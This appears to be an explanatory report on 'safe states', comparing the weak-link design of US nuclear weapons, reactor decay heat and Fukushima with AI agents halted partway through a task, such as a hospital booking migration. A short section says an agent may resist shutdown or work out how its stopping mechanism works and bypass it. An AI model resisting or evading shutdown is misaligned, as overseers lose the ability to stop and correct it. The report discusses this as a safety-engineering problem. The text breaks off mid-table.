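# Safe states for nuclear weapons and for AI agents: can a deployed agent fail as harmlessly as a weapon that goes inert?

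## What a safe state is, and why some machines have one

A safe state is a condition in which a system does no serious harm and can remain without further control. Engineers look for one early in the design of a dangerous machine so that they can put the machine in that state when a part breaks. Modern US nuclear weapons have a safe state. Their designers included parts that fail early in a fire or a crash, and once those parts have failed the weapon is inert, meaning that it can never produce a nuclear explosion, though it may still burn or scatter radioactive material. The weapon then stays inert without anyone controlling it, and its failure interrupts no task because it was not in use.

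An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps with little supervision. Suppose someone halts an agent while it is moving a hospital's appointments from an old booking system to a new one. The agent now does nothing, just like the weapon, but some patients are in the old system, some are in the new one, and a few are in neither. The halt neither finished the move nor undid it, and people were counting on it to be done by the time the clinic opens at eight.

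### What engineers mean by "safe"

Engineers define a safe state more loosely than the first sentence above does. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of a general standard for safety electronics, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines it as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved". A note adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment, perhaps indefinitely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines a safe state for cars as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

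Under either definition, an airliner in level flight is in a safe state. Those definitions suit engineers who certify airliners, but they are less useful for a comparison with an inert weapon, whose main appeal is that it stays safe without anyone controlling it. They would also let almost any well-supervised agent count as safe while running. This report therefore uses a stricter definition, which excludes conditions that last only under control.

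"Fail-safe" describes a design in which a failure leads to a safe state. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, applies the word to anything that can still reach or stay in a safe state when something fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) is stricter. It calls a component fail-safe only with respect to a stated failure, and that failure must lead directly to safety. If safety depends on a backup system switching on, the component does not qualify.

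The IEC left the concept of fail-safe out of its 1997 draft. It thought the idea could be useful for fairly simple devices whose ways of failing are known, but inappropriate for the full range of programmable electronics. An AI agent has many more ways to fail than the industrial controllers the IEC had in mind, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Some machines cannot stop safely, at least not immediately. Their designers aim for fail-operational behaviour, which means that the machine keeps working after a failure. Graceful degradation is a middle course between stopping and carrying on, in which a machine loses functions in steps and keeps the most important service longest. Spacecraft, for example, can stop most of their mission while keeping the radio link. According to *Failure state*, a page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, a spacecraft that detects a threat to its own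 health can put itself into a mode in which it still generates enough power and takes commands from the ground.

Stolte and colleagues formalize these distinctions. For any combination of faults *f*, they give the system a score *o(f)*: 1 if it stays safe and still does its job, 0 if it stays safe but stops doing its job, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, expected of a fault-free system.

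| Behaviour after the fault | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | Electronic steering with two motors, either of them strong enough alone |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1, *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine's "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | An automated car that pulls over and stops |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | A car whose only steering motor dies at speed |

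In the steering example, when motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack, so it applies no torque. Motor A has failed safely, but whether the steering has also failed safely depends on motor B. If B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational; if B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. Without B, nobody could steer the moving car. Stolte and colleagues conclude that engineers can judge a safe state only by also considering the neighbouring systems. Even the car at the roadside relies on other drivers to go round it. Fowler (2022) similarly argues in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that a system's physical, operating and legal surroundings help determine whether it is safe.

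Halting an agent's model is much like letting motor A go slack. The model is then inactive, but the hospital's appointments are still in two places.

### Four tests

Four tests make the strict definition usable:

1. The state is harmless.
2. It stays harmless without control.
3. The system can reach it in time from any operating condition.
4. The system gets there without the cooperation of the part that failed.

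No standard lists these four criteria together. They are this report's own, and they are demanding. The first two are the parts of the definition of a safe state. The other two concern the transition to that state, because a machine can have a good safe state and still fail to reach it. The IAEA analysed this transition for reactor safety equipment in 1991. To move from normal running to its safety function, a device needs a signal to start the change, a force to carry it out, and a means of continuing afterwards. The agency calls a device passive if it contains all three, and active if it needs any of them from outside.

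An escalator nearly passes all four tests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) sorts machine stops into four kinds and uses the escalator as the defining example of the "simple" stop, in which anyone nearby can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and stopping does not normally add to the danger. A stopped escalator can be used as a staircase, the brake holds it still with nobody in attendance, it stops within moments, and cutting power to the motor works whatever has gone wrong in the controls. It passes the fourth test only for some failures, because if the brake is broken, a crowded escalator can run downwards under the weight of its riders. The stop signal is also a weak point because it comes from bystanders, who Perez notes often fail to press the button.

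A chemical plant's safe state is harder to reach. While the plant runs, the process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt may release them all at once, as a runaway reaction, an overpressure or a cloud of toxic or flammable gas. So the plant needs what Perez calls a "sequenced" stop. Trained operators follow written procedures to shut it down in a set order, with engineered protections as backup. In a stirred reactor, for example, they might shut off the feed first but keep the stirrer and the cooling water running until the reaction has subsided.

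The plant passes the first two tests once it is cold, depressurised and empty of anything reactive. The third is harder, because the time the plant needs depends on where in the process the fault occurs, and the intermediate states may also need control. The *Safe State* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, notes that a state that is safe for one purpose may make a different hazardous event more likely. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, gives opening a valve to relieve pressure as a typical way of making a plant safe. This protects the vessel but could endanger people outside, depending on what the valve releases.

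For the fourth test, plants use a separate protection system with its own sensor and electronics, so that the faulty controller does not have to shut itself down. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a design in which a self-checking circuit provides a second way to switch off if the protection system develops a fault. This design is still not completely fail-safe, because it has only a certain probability of being available when needed.

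### A reactor that is off but not yet safe

The difference between "off" and "safe" is clearer in a nuclear reactor than in either of these machines. A reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. When control rods slide into the core, they absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and fission nearly stops within seconds. But the fragments of atoms that have already split remain radioactive, and as they decay they keep producing heat, called decay heat, which no switch can turn off.

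Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts a reactor's decay heat at about 6 to 7 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1 per cent within a day. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives similar figures of roughly 7 per cent at first, so that a 1,000-megawatt reactor still produces 70 megawatts, then about 2 per cent within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. The operator-training text *Shutdown* gives lower figures, 5 to 6 per cent at first and under 1 per cent after about an hour. Some variation is expected, since the amount depends on how hard and how long the reactor had been running. The heat persists for years, and spent fuel still gives off about 2 kilowatts per tonne after three years, according to the European Nuclear Society.

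Those percentages are enough heat to boil a lot of water. TEPCO's *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013), a booklet by the Japanese utility that ran the plant, uses the example of a reactor with a rated heat output of about 3,300 megawatts. Seven per cent of that is 231 megawatts. Five hours after shutdown, the core can still boil away a tonne of water every few minutes. The reactor vessel holds about 400 tonnes of water. Without a fresh supply, it would boil dry in less than a day, and the fuel would overheat well before that.

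Nuclear engineers therefore include cooling in their definitions of a safe state. The IAEA's 2022 safety glossary defines a "safe state" as one in which the chain reaction has stopped and the basic safety functions, including heat removal, can remain stable "for a long time". A plant is in a "controlled state" if it can maintain those functions long enough for its operators to bring it to a safe state. Electropedia's definition of *safe shutdown* (2014) also requires stable removal of the remaining heat.

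At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut off power from the grid, but emergency diesel generators started and cooling began. In the IAEA's terms, the reactors were by then in a controlled state at best. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami arrived. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had prepared for a wave of 6.1 metres, but the water around these reactors reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres. The tsunami wrecked the seaside pumps that carried heat to the ocean and flooded generators, switchgear and batteries.

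The main cooling systems needed AC power, and the American Nuclear Society lists several that were unavailable at all three reactors after the tsunami. Unit 3's batteries, unlike those of the other two, stayed dry, and the Government of Japan reported that a cooling pump driven by the reactor's own steam restarted at 16:03 and ran until 11:36 the next morning. But the pump only moved water into the core, and without the seawater pumps the heat had no route out of the plant.

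In each of the three units, the water level fell and exposed the fuel, which reacted with steam to make hydrogen and then melted. Hydrogen explosions followed at Units 1 and 3, and radioactive material escaped. Unit 2 at the sister station, Fukushima Daini, went through the same earthquake and tsunami but kept enough working equipment to remove the heat, and it reached cold shutdown, with its water below 100°C. TEPCO ran both stations and had an interest in blaming the tsunami rather than the earthquake for the damage, but whichever was the cause, the chain reaction had stopped on the first afternoon, before the fuel melted.

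So a reactor quickly passes the third and fourth tests for fission but fails the second for decay heat. That failure is a matter of degree. The IAEA uses "grace period" for the time a plant stays safe after an accident without staff action, and it advises against the phrase "walkaway safe", which might suggest that the staff can leave. Designers can lengthen the grace period with passive cooling, but they cannot make it infinite at the moment of shutdown. For many machines, and perhaps for some agents, the most accurate answer to the second test may be a number of hours or days.

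### The question for AI agents

The railway is Perez's main example of the third kind of stop, the "networked" stop. Halting one train affects the trains behind it, so a passenger's alarm has to reach the driver, and controllers have to fit the halt into the rest of the traffic. Perez puts AI agents in a separate category. An agent's work runs through models, tools, cloud services and other organisations' systems. The developer, the business using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each halt part of it, but none can halt all of it, and effects already produced elsewhere persist. The agent may also work out how the stopping mechanism functions and bypass it.

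That last category combines two difficulties that can occur separately. An agent may stop as soon as it is told and still leave the hospital's appointments in two places, or it may resist being stopped even though its work could be interrupted without harm. Much of the theoretical work concerns resistance, under the name "the shutdown problem", which is how to design a capable agent that shuts down when told and does not try to prevent anyone from telling it to. A solution would help with the third and fourth tests, but it would not settle what condition the agent's surroundings are in afterwards.

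Can an AI agent working in a business, a market or a public utility enter any state that passes all four tests? The evidence on weapons includes design documents and accident records, some from accidents in which weapons burned or broke apart. The evidence on agents is newer and more scattered. It includes the formal theory of shutdown, controlled tests, incidents in which operators stopped automated systems already in use, and cases in which people lost an AI service they depended on. There are also proposals for fallbacks, meaning the simpler system, older model or human crew that takes over when an agent halts, and legal rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which already requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI "in a safe state".

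## How a weak link makes a weapon inert: the design documents

Early nuclear weapons had a simpler safe state. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. An accident before then could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until the last moment. But inserting the capsule was slow, and Cold War planners wanted weapons ready at once. Wolfgang (2012) also points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that nobody can realistically insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, US weapons therefore left the factory with the nuclear material already sealed inside. A sealed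 weapon may sit fully assembled in storage for decades, and its own parts have to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion all that time.

At first engineers relied on switches in the firing circuit and on hopeful assumptions about accidents. They expected a fire to melt solder and break the circuit, and a short to ground to turn the weapon into a dud. In the late 1960s, after a run of bomber accidents, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, tested such assumptions and found important ones false. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a "burned board room" where Sandia's safety engineers showed managers and Pentagon visitors what fire did to weapon electronics. In an accident, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, a circuit board could melt and form new short circuits, and impact or stray voltage could close a switch.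 In Plummer and Greenwood's account, the basic mistake had been to rely on accident damage, such as charred insulation and melted solder, to make the weapon safe.

Sandia's replacement, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, is based on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. The public descriptions explain the logic in notional terms, and their diagrams don't show any actual US weapon.

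### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability

Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts that could use it to cause a nuclear explosion. A barrier encloses those parts in a volume called the exclusion region. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the barrier must block every form of energy at levels that could produce a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, since some energy must get in when the president orders its use. The barrier therefore includes a strong link, a rugged switch that forms part of the barrier while locked and gives firing energy a path inward once enabled. A Sandia manager quoted in Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* compares it to a vault door. Strong links are mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanical parts behave in an accident. They are also intricate. The electrical strong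 link in one submarine warhead has 180 unique parts.

Incompatibility concerns the signal that operates the strong link. Many older safety switches used small motors that ran on 28 volts, the ordinary supply of the aircraft carrying the bomb, so a loose wire could operate them. A strong link instead needs a "unique signal", a sequence of events, often 24, each of one of two types. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a one-way maze. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong one leads to a dead end, where the strong link locks in its safe position.

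Twenty-four two-way choices give about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a source that tossed a fair coin for every event would succeed about once in 17 million attempts. Spray and Cooper did not want to depend on that figure, because stray signals in an accident are far from random. Cable layout, materials and computer programming all make some signals more likely than others, in ways that are "unknown and unknowable". Spray and Cooper therefore looked for patterns that any tendency towards repeatable behaviour would make harder to produce. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, reproduces an example with twelve events of each kind, in which the kind changes at 11 of the 23 steps. A circuit stuck on one output would lock that strong link by the second event, and a circuit that alternated would lock it by the third.

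The weapon does not store the unique signal's pattern, which comes from outside when the crew deliberately arms the weapon. Designers therefore don't have to predict how the wiring between the crew's controls and the strong link will behave in a crash. Only the input device and the strong link have to respond predictably. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. It doesn't need to be secret like a password because it protects against accidents, and other systems guard against unauthorized people.

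A weapon needs a way to become inoperable because every barrier eventually gives way. Jet fuel and rocket propellant burn hot enough to weaken even exotic alloys. Designers therefore choose a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, called the weak link, and make it fail early and permanently. A common choice is the capacitor that stores electrical energy for the detonators, built with materials that melt at a relatively low temperature. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel sprinkler head does.

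Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, combines the principles in one condition, which Sandia calls assured safety: isolation must last until a part needed for detonation has become irreversibly inoperable. A weapon can meet this condition by staying isolated or by losing that part before isolation fails. Suppose a truck carrying a weapon brings down a power line, but there is no fire. In Wolfgang's version of this accident, the weak link survives and the two strong links keep the current out. The weapon is safe but not inert, because it would still work if someone sent the right signals. It stays safe as long as the strong links hold, but a fire can destroy them.

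### A fire, step by step

Wolfgang's second accident adds burning fuel to the downed power line. Donnell's slides for the 2011 paper give example failure temperatures: 300°F (about 150°C) for a capacitor and 1,100°F (about 590°C) for a strong link. With those temperatures, the accident would run roughly as follows.

1. The crash breaks or bypasses the switch that protects the weapon in ordinary handling. Current from the power line reaches the strong links, which have not received their unique signals and stay locked.
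2. Fire chars the wiring outside the barrier and produces stray voltages. If a strong link registers one of these as a wrong event, it locks for good. If it does not recognize the voltage as an event at all, it stays as it was.
3. Heat spreads inward. At about 150°C the capacitor's material melts, and the weapon can no longer store the energy to fire its detonators. The strong links are still sound, so for a while the weapon is both isolated and inert.
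4. Towards 590°C the strong links soften and may let current through. The current finds no working capacitor.
5. The fire burns out. The capacitor does not recover as it cools.

The chemical explosive may burn or detonate at any point in this sequence and scatter radioactive material, and the weak link does not prevent this. A dead capacitor alone also does not rule out every route to a nuclear explosion. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) sorts the routes into three "doors". Energy comes through the front door when it uses the weapon's own firing supply, through the side door when it operates the detonators in some other way, and through the back door when it sets off the explosive directly.

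The melted capacitor keeps the firing electronics from setting off the detonators. Plummer and Greenwood describe a later device that also guards the detonators themselves. It holds a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge, and the pellet doubles as a weak link. This protects the weapon even if a crash tears the firing electronics away from the explosive. Because an accident could also set off the explosive directly, an inert weapon depends on a carefully designed explosive package as well as a weak link. Designers rely on "one-point safety": if the explosive goes off at a single point, as it probably would in a crash or fire, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. In 2011 Donnell reported that no design requirement yet existed for an accident that set off the explosive at several points at once, although designers had to evaluate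 the possibility.

### Why designers trust a melting point

Sandia wants each weak link to depend on melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength, which Donnell calls first principles of physics and chemistry. A material melts at the same temperature whether the heat comes from a burning truck or a burning bomber. Brewer's 2018 slides give the practical reasons for relying on such properties. Engineers can identify, analyse and test them, reproduce them in manufacture and verify them in the finished part, but they could do none of this for the way a scorched circuit board shorts.

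The features are also passive. Brewer contrasts an air bag, which must be triggered, with a physical barrier, which is already in place. A weak link has to change to work, but Brewer still describes its action as passive. This is reasonable because the link needs no sensor, battery or command. In the IAEA's terms, the heat of the accident is both the signal and the force, and because the damage is permanent, nothing has to keep operating afterward.

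Sandia's designers could not have worked from a list of likely accidents. Donnell warns that one accident may bring fire, crushing, shock and unintended electricity, and tells designers to assume that these occur together or in the worst possible order. Wolfgang notes that in one 1964 accident, bombs went from extreme cold on an icy taxiway to the heat of a fuel fire, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Testing cannot solve the problem either, because burning or crushing real weapons is prohibitively expensive and the facilities for some tests do not exist. Donnell also argues that no number of destructive tests would cover every possible accident. So designers ask the narrower question of which part fails first as conditions get worse.

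The answer to that question also depends on where the heat goes. Donnell cautions in another slide that the most severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous. A fire that engulfs a weapon will melt its capacitor quickly, but a smaller flame on one side could heat a strong link while the capacitor stays cool. Plummer and Greenwood report that the first generation of strong links had this weakness because the capacitor was not always close by, and certain local hot spots could defeat the strong link before the capacitor had irreversibly failed. Ideally the two sit side by side and are exposed to the same heat. The weak link must also suit the type of accident. One that melts offers no protection against crushing, which is why Weaver says that designers are encouraged to add weak links for impact or crushing.

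### The limits of 1968

Before 1968, it was unclear how sure designers had to be that the parts would fail in the right order. Weaver recounts that agencies quoted probabilities without specifying whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some also multiplied in the low probability of an accident, which made the weapons look safer.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits that removed most of the ambiguity. Until the weapon receives its prearm signal, the first step towards deliberate use, the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion may be no higher than:

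- one in a billion over a weapon's whole lifetime in normal environments, meaning the storage, handling and operating conditions in which the weapon should work reliably;
- one in a million per accident, or per exposure to an abnormal environment, in which the weapon need not work.

The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so designers can't count careful driving or flying toward meeting it. Both limits remain essentially in force, and Brewer lists them among the current requirements in his 2018 slides. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, still aims to prevent unintended or unauthorized detonation.

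Engineers could not directly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, because Wolfgang estimates that they would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts for testing, far more than the weapons would ever use. Sandia therefore divides the requirement between subsystems. If two subsystems each fail in no more than one in a thousand accidents, and their failures are independent, both will fail together in no more than one in a million. A third subsystem, which only needs to work in normal conditions, brings the failure rate in those conditions to one in a billion.

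Even a failure rate of one in a thousand is hard to prove. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence that one subsystem meets that rate, under one particular set of conditions. A part that fails at exactly that rate has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row, which falls to one half at *n* = 693. Reaching 50 per cent confidence in a rate of one in a million would take about 693,000 tests without a failure.

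Brewer writes that Sandia "asserts" that its designs meet the limits, based on physical principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separate assessment group, with its own funding and managers, then tries to find fault with the assertion. This seems an honest way to describe a number that no experiment could establish, so "one in a million" is best read as a design target with reasons behind it.

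### The race between the links

A severe fire will eventually defeat both strong links, so the division into two subsystems no longer works as planned. The weak link then has to provide the whole one-in-a-million assurance by failing before they do. Wolfgang calls this the thermal race and illustrates it by asking whether a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar would melt sooner.

Let *W* be the time at which the weak link fails and *S* the time at which the strong link fails. Safety is assured if *W* comes before *S* and lost if *S* comes before *W*. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, work out the chance of the wrong order. For a given fire, if the two failure times are independent, it is

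P(*S* < *W*) = ∫ P(*W* > *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the strong link's failure time. In words, take each moment at which the strong link might fail, multiply its likelihood by the chance that the weak link is still intact at that moment, and add up the results.

Helton and colleagues illustrate the method with deliberately poor links. Both start at 100°C. The weak link warms by 2°C a minute and the strong link by 2.1°C. Each is equally likely to fail at any temperature in its range, which is 200 to 600°C for the weak link and 500 to 1,000°C for the strong link. Because these ranges overlap, the strong link can fail first. This can happen only if it fails below 625°C, since by the time it reaches that temperature the weak link has reached 600°C and must have failed. The strong link has a 25 per cent chance of failing below 625°C, and when it does, the weak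 link is still intact about 15 per cent of the time. The probability that the strong link fails first is therefore 0.0372, or nearly 4 per cent.

If the strong link fails before the weak link, the weapon is no longer guaranteed to be safe, but it could detonate only if energy of the right kind also got through before the weak link failed. A nuclear explosion is therefore less likely than the strong link failing first, so limiting the probability of that failure to one in a million, as below, is cautious.

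The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in a certain fire the weak link fails after 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the strong link fails after 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The two times are independent and normally distributed.

*Margins associated with loss of assured safety*, by Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, uses the gap *S* − *W* as a measure of margin. Here the gap averages 40 − 20 = 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²) = √20, or about 4.47 minutes. The links fail in the wrong order when the gap falls below zero, which is 20 ÷ 4.47 = 4.47 standard deviations below the average. For a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 4 in a million.

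So a strong link that lasts twice as long as the weak link, on average, still misses the limit. To reach one in a million, the average gap must be 4.75 standard deviations, or about 21.3 minutes. Adding 80 seconds to that gap cuts the risk to a quarter. Such sensitivity is a reason to doubt the result, which depends on the extreme tails of two bell curves. A few hundred tests would show almost nothing about the shape of those tails. Designers do better to choose materials whose failure temperatures are far apart, like the 300°F and 1,100°F on Donnell's slide, so that the exact shape hardly matters.

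The calculation is more complicated for real weapons. With two strong links, "losing the race" could mean that both fail before the weak link or that either one does. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, give formulas for such cases and check them by treating all the links as identical. With one weak link and one strong link, the chance that the strong link fails first is then one half, as it should be. With one weak link and two strong ones, the chance of losing the race is one third if both strong links must fail before the weak link and two thirds if either is enough. A second strong link therefore helps only if it can block the energy alone. The simple calculation also assumes that a link fails as soon as it reaches its failure temperature. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2022), in *Probability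 of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, extend the model to links that degrade first and fail after a delay.

### When failures share a cause

The sum of squares under that root sign is valid only if the two failure times are unrelated. In a fire they are bound to be related, but the relation need not be harmful. If a hotter fire halved all the failure times in the invented example, the average gap would shrink to 10 minutes and its standard deviation to 2.24 minutes, and the chance of the wrong order would still be about 4 in a million. The danger comes from causes that delay the weak link while hastening the strong link, or that affect only the strong link. A flame on the wrong side of the weapon could have either effect.

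| Assumption in the invented example | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Independent failure times, average gap 20 minutes | about 4 in a million |
| Independent failure times, average gap 21.3 minutes | about 1 in a million |
| Gap 20 minutes, but one link tends to fail late when the other fails early (correlation −0.5) | about 80 in a million |
| Gap 20 minutes, but one fire in 1,000 heats the strong link first and makes the order a coin toss | about 500 in a million |

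The rare kind of fire in the last row contributes over a hundred times as much risk as all the ordinary fires combined, and a test programme might never produce it. Making the capacitor melt slightly sooner would barely change the total risk, but moving it next to the strong link might remove the problem.

The multiplication of subsystems is open to the same objection. Brewer's 2009 slides state the general rule for two failures, A and B:

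P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Multiplying one in a thousand by one in a thousand is correct only if the second subsystem is no more likely to fail once the first has failed. If 1 per cent of the events that defeat the first subsystem also defeat the second, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in a million, about eleven times the limit. If every such event defeats both, the second subsystem adds no protection, and the chance of losing both is one in a thousand.

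Sandia's remedy is to make the subsystems differ as much as possible in material, location, orientation, type of energy and, where practical, design team. Space limits how far this can go. Plummer and Greenwood would like each strong link to have its own independent weak link, but they acknowledge that this is not always possible, because room is short and only some kinds of weak link are acceptable. Shared causes of failure can also be human, so two signatures on a form may represent little more than one inspection. Brewer warns that people tend to overestimate the independence of redundant safeguards, and that an inspector who expects a colleague's work to be sound will check it less carefully.

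In 1990, only half of the US stockpile had this design, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Design Safety*, all US warheads meet the safety criteria, but some warhead types still lack some available safety features because designers trade these features against performance.

### The inert weapon on the four tests

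**Is the state harmless?** It is only partly harmless. An inert weapon won't produce a nuclear explosion, which is by far the worst outcome, but it can still catch fire, explode chemically or contaminate its surroundings. Designers can make it this safe because the military stops requiring the weapon to work as soon as an accident begins, an unusual concession. Brewer suggests in *Nuclear safety design principles & the concept of independence* that the approach could help other high-consequence fields, and Donnell's slides apply the idea of assured safety to dams and electrical grids. But a grid that irreversibly disabled itself in an emergency would cut off power to the hospitals that depend on it.

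The inert weapon does best on the test of whether it stays safe without control. Once its capacitor has melted, it needs no power, staff or cooling to stay inert, whereas a reactor that has just shut down needs all three to stay safe. The weapon beside the downed power line does slightly less well, because it depends on strong links that a later fire could still destroy.

**Can the weapon reach the state in time from any operating condition?** Before the prearm signal, it can with very high probability, provided the designers included a weak link for that kind of accident. After the signal, the requirements are intentionally looser because the weapon is on its way to being used. From then until the firing system is armed close to the target, Brewer's 2018 slides allow a chance of unintended detonation of one in a thousand for a bomb and one in ten thousand for a missile warhead.

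The weapon does not depend on the part that failed to become inert. The capacitor melts whether or not the wiring, the strong links or the crew are doing what they should, and no damaged component has to detect its own damage. The only exception would be an accident that ruined the strong link but shielded the weak link from the heat, so designers try to put the two side by side.

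## What weapon accidents show about the inert state and its limits

The best-known American weapon accidents did not test the weak link because they happened before Sandia thought of it. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the idea to mid-1969. Stevens managed the department that developed the weak link and writes with a participant's grudges, but is frank about Sandia's mistakes. By 1969, bombers carrying nuclear weapons had broken up over North Carolina, burned on an airfield in Indiana, and crashed in Spain and Greenland. None of the weapons produced a nuclear explosion, for reasons that ranged from sound design to something close to luck.

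### Four bomber accidents

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down on its parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart in waterlogged farmland. Searchers dug 50 feet down but did not recover one part, which contained uranium.

The bomb that landed gently was the more worrying one. Designers of that period treated the conditions of a drop, such as the change in air pressure, as signs of a deliberate release. A fall from a disintegrating aircraft produces much the same conditions, so switches in the bomb closed. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, concluded in a 1969 memo, since declassified, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

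A bomb's ready/safe switch could move easily. In 1962, crews at an overseas base unloaded four bombs from an aircraft and found their ready/safe switches in the armed position. Stevens reports that a Sandia engineer took seven months to trace the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft, which had connected a disused radar-heating circuit to an arming line. The Department of Defense did not class the incident as an accident, so it does not appear in the official record.

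In December 1964, a B-58 was taxiing on ice at Bunker Hill air base, Indiana, when jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. According to Donnell's extract from the official account, its landing gear struck a light fixture, a concrete base and an electrical manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire. Parts of the five weapons on board burned. Donnell cites the accident as one reason designers now plan for several stresses at once. Sandia learned very little from it at the time; Stevens recalls no particular concern among its weapon developers about how their hardware behaved in accidents.

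On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling over Palomares, Spain. One of its four bombs came down on land and another in the sea, and both could be recovered. The chemical explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, where fire and explosion destroyed all four of its bombs and contaminated the ice.

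At Palomares and Thule the explosive detonated but produced no nuclear yield. A weak link in the firing circuit would not have affected this outcome, because the impact or the fire set off the explosive directly. The design of the explosive package probably prevented a yield, but in those same years its designers were finding that it gave less protection than they had supposed. According to Stevens, they put the chance of a nuclear yield at about one in 1,000 if the explosion began at a particular point. They reached one in a million only by multiplying this by another one in 1,000, for the chance that an accident would set off the explosive at that point. A new wording of the requirement in April 1968 ruled out this second factor by applying the limit to whichever point the explosion starts from.

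### What fire does to a circuit

Engineers had wanted weapons to fail safely all along. In October 1961, nine months after Goldsboro, the three US weapon laboratories issued a statement of principles that called for "fail-safe" design. But the engineers lacked evidence about how damaged parts behave.

Sandia gathered that evidence between 1969 and 1972. Its engineers first heated bare samples, such as the plastic coating of copper wire, and then circuit boards sealed in protective plastic. When organic insulation gets hot enough without oxygen, it decomposes irreversibly and its electrical resistance drops sharply. The resulting char conducts electricity, so a fire that was supposed to break circuits can create new ones. For every combination of board and plastic that Sandia tested, engineers should expect short circuits within some range of temperatures and times.

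In another test, engineers sent a very high current through the ground circuit of a board from a new weapon, the W72. Charred plastic and splattered metal connected circuits that were meant to stay separate. Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production and recall the five or so units already built. Later units had fuses to stop such currents.

To study how a weapon could fail while avoiding secrecy rules, Stevens's staff analysed an imaginary electric stove whose switches resembled those of an early nuclear weapon. Even for the stove, Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far more possible failure paths than anyone could examine. This result helped persuade the group to look for one part whose failure they could predict.

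### Thirty-two accidents without a detonation

Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, rightly calls the nuclear safety record "perfect", but 32 accidents is a small sample.

Suppose that each accident had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 32 without one is (1 − *p*)³². This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.089, so at 95 per cent confidence the record rules out only values above roughly 9 per cent per accident. Much lower values fit it comfortably, but it can hardly tell them apart:

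| True chance of a nuclear detonation per accident | Chance of none in 32 accidents |
|---|---|
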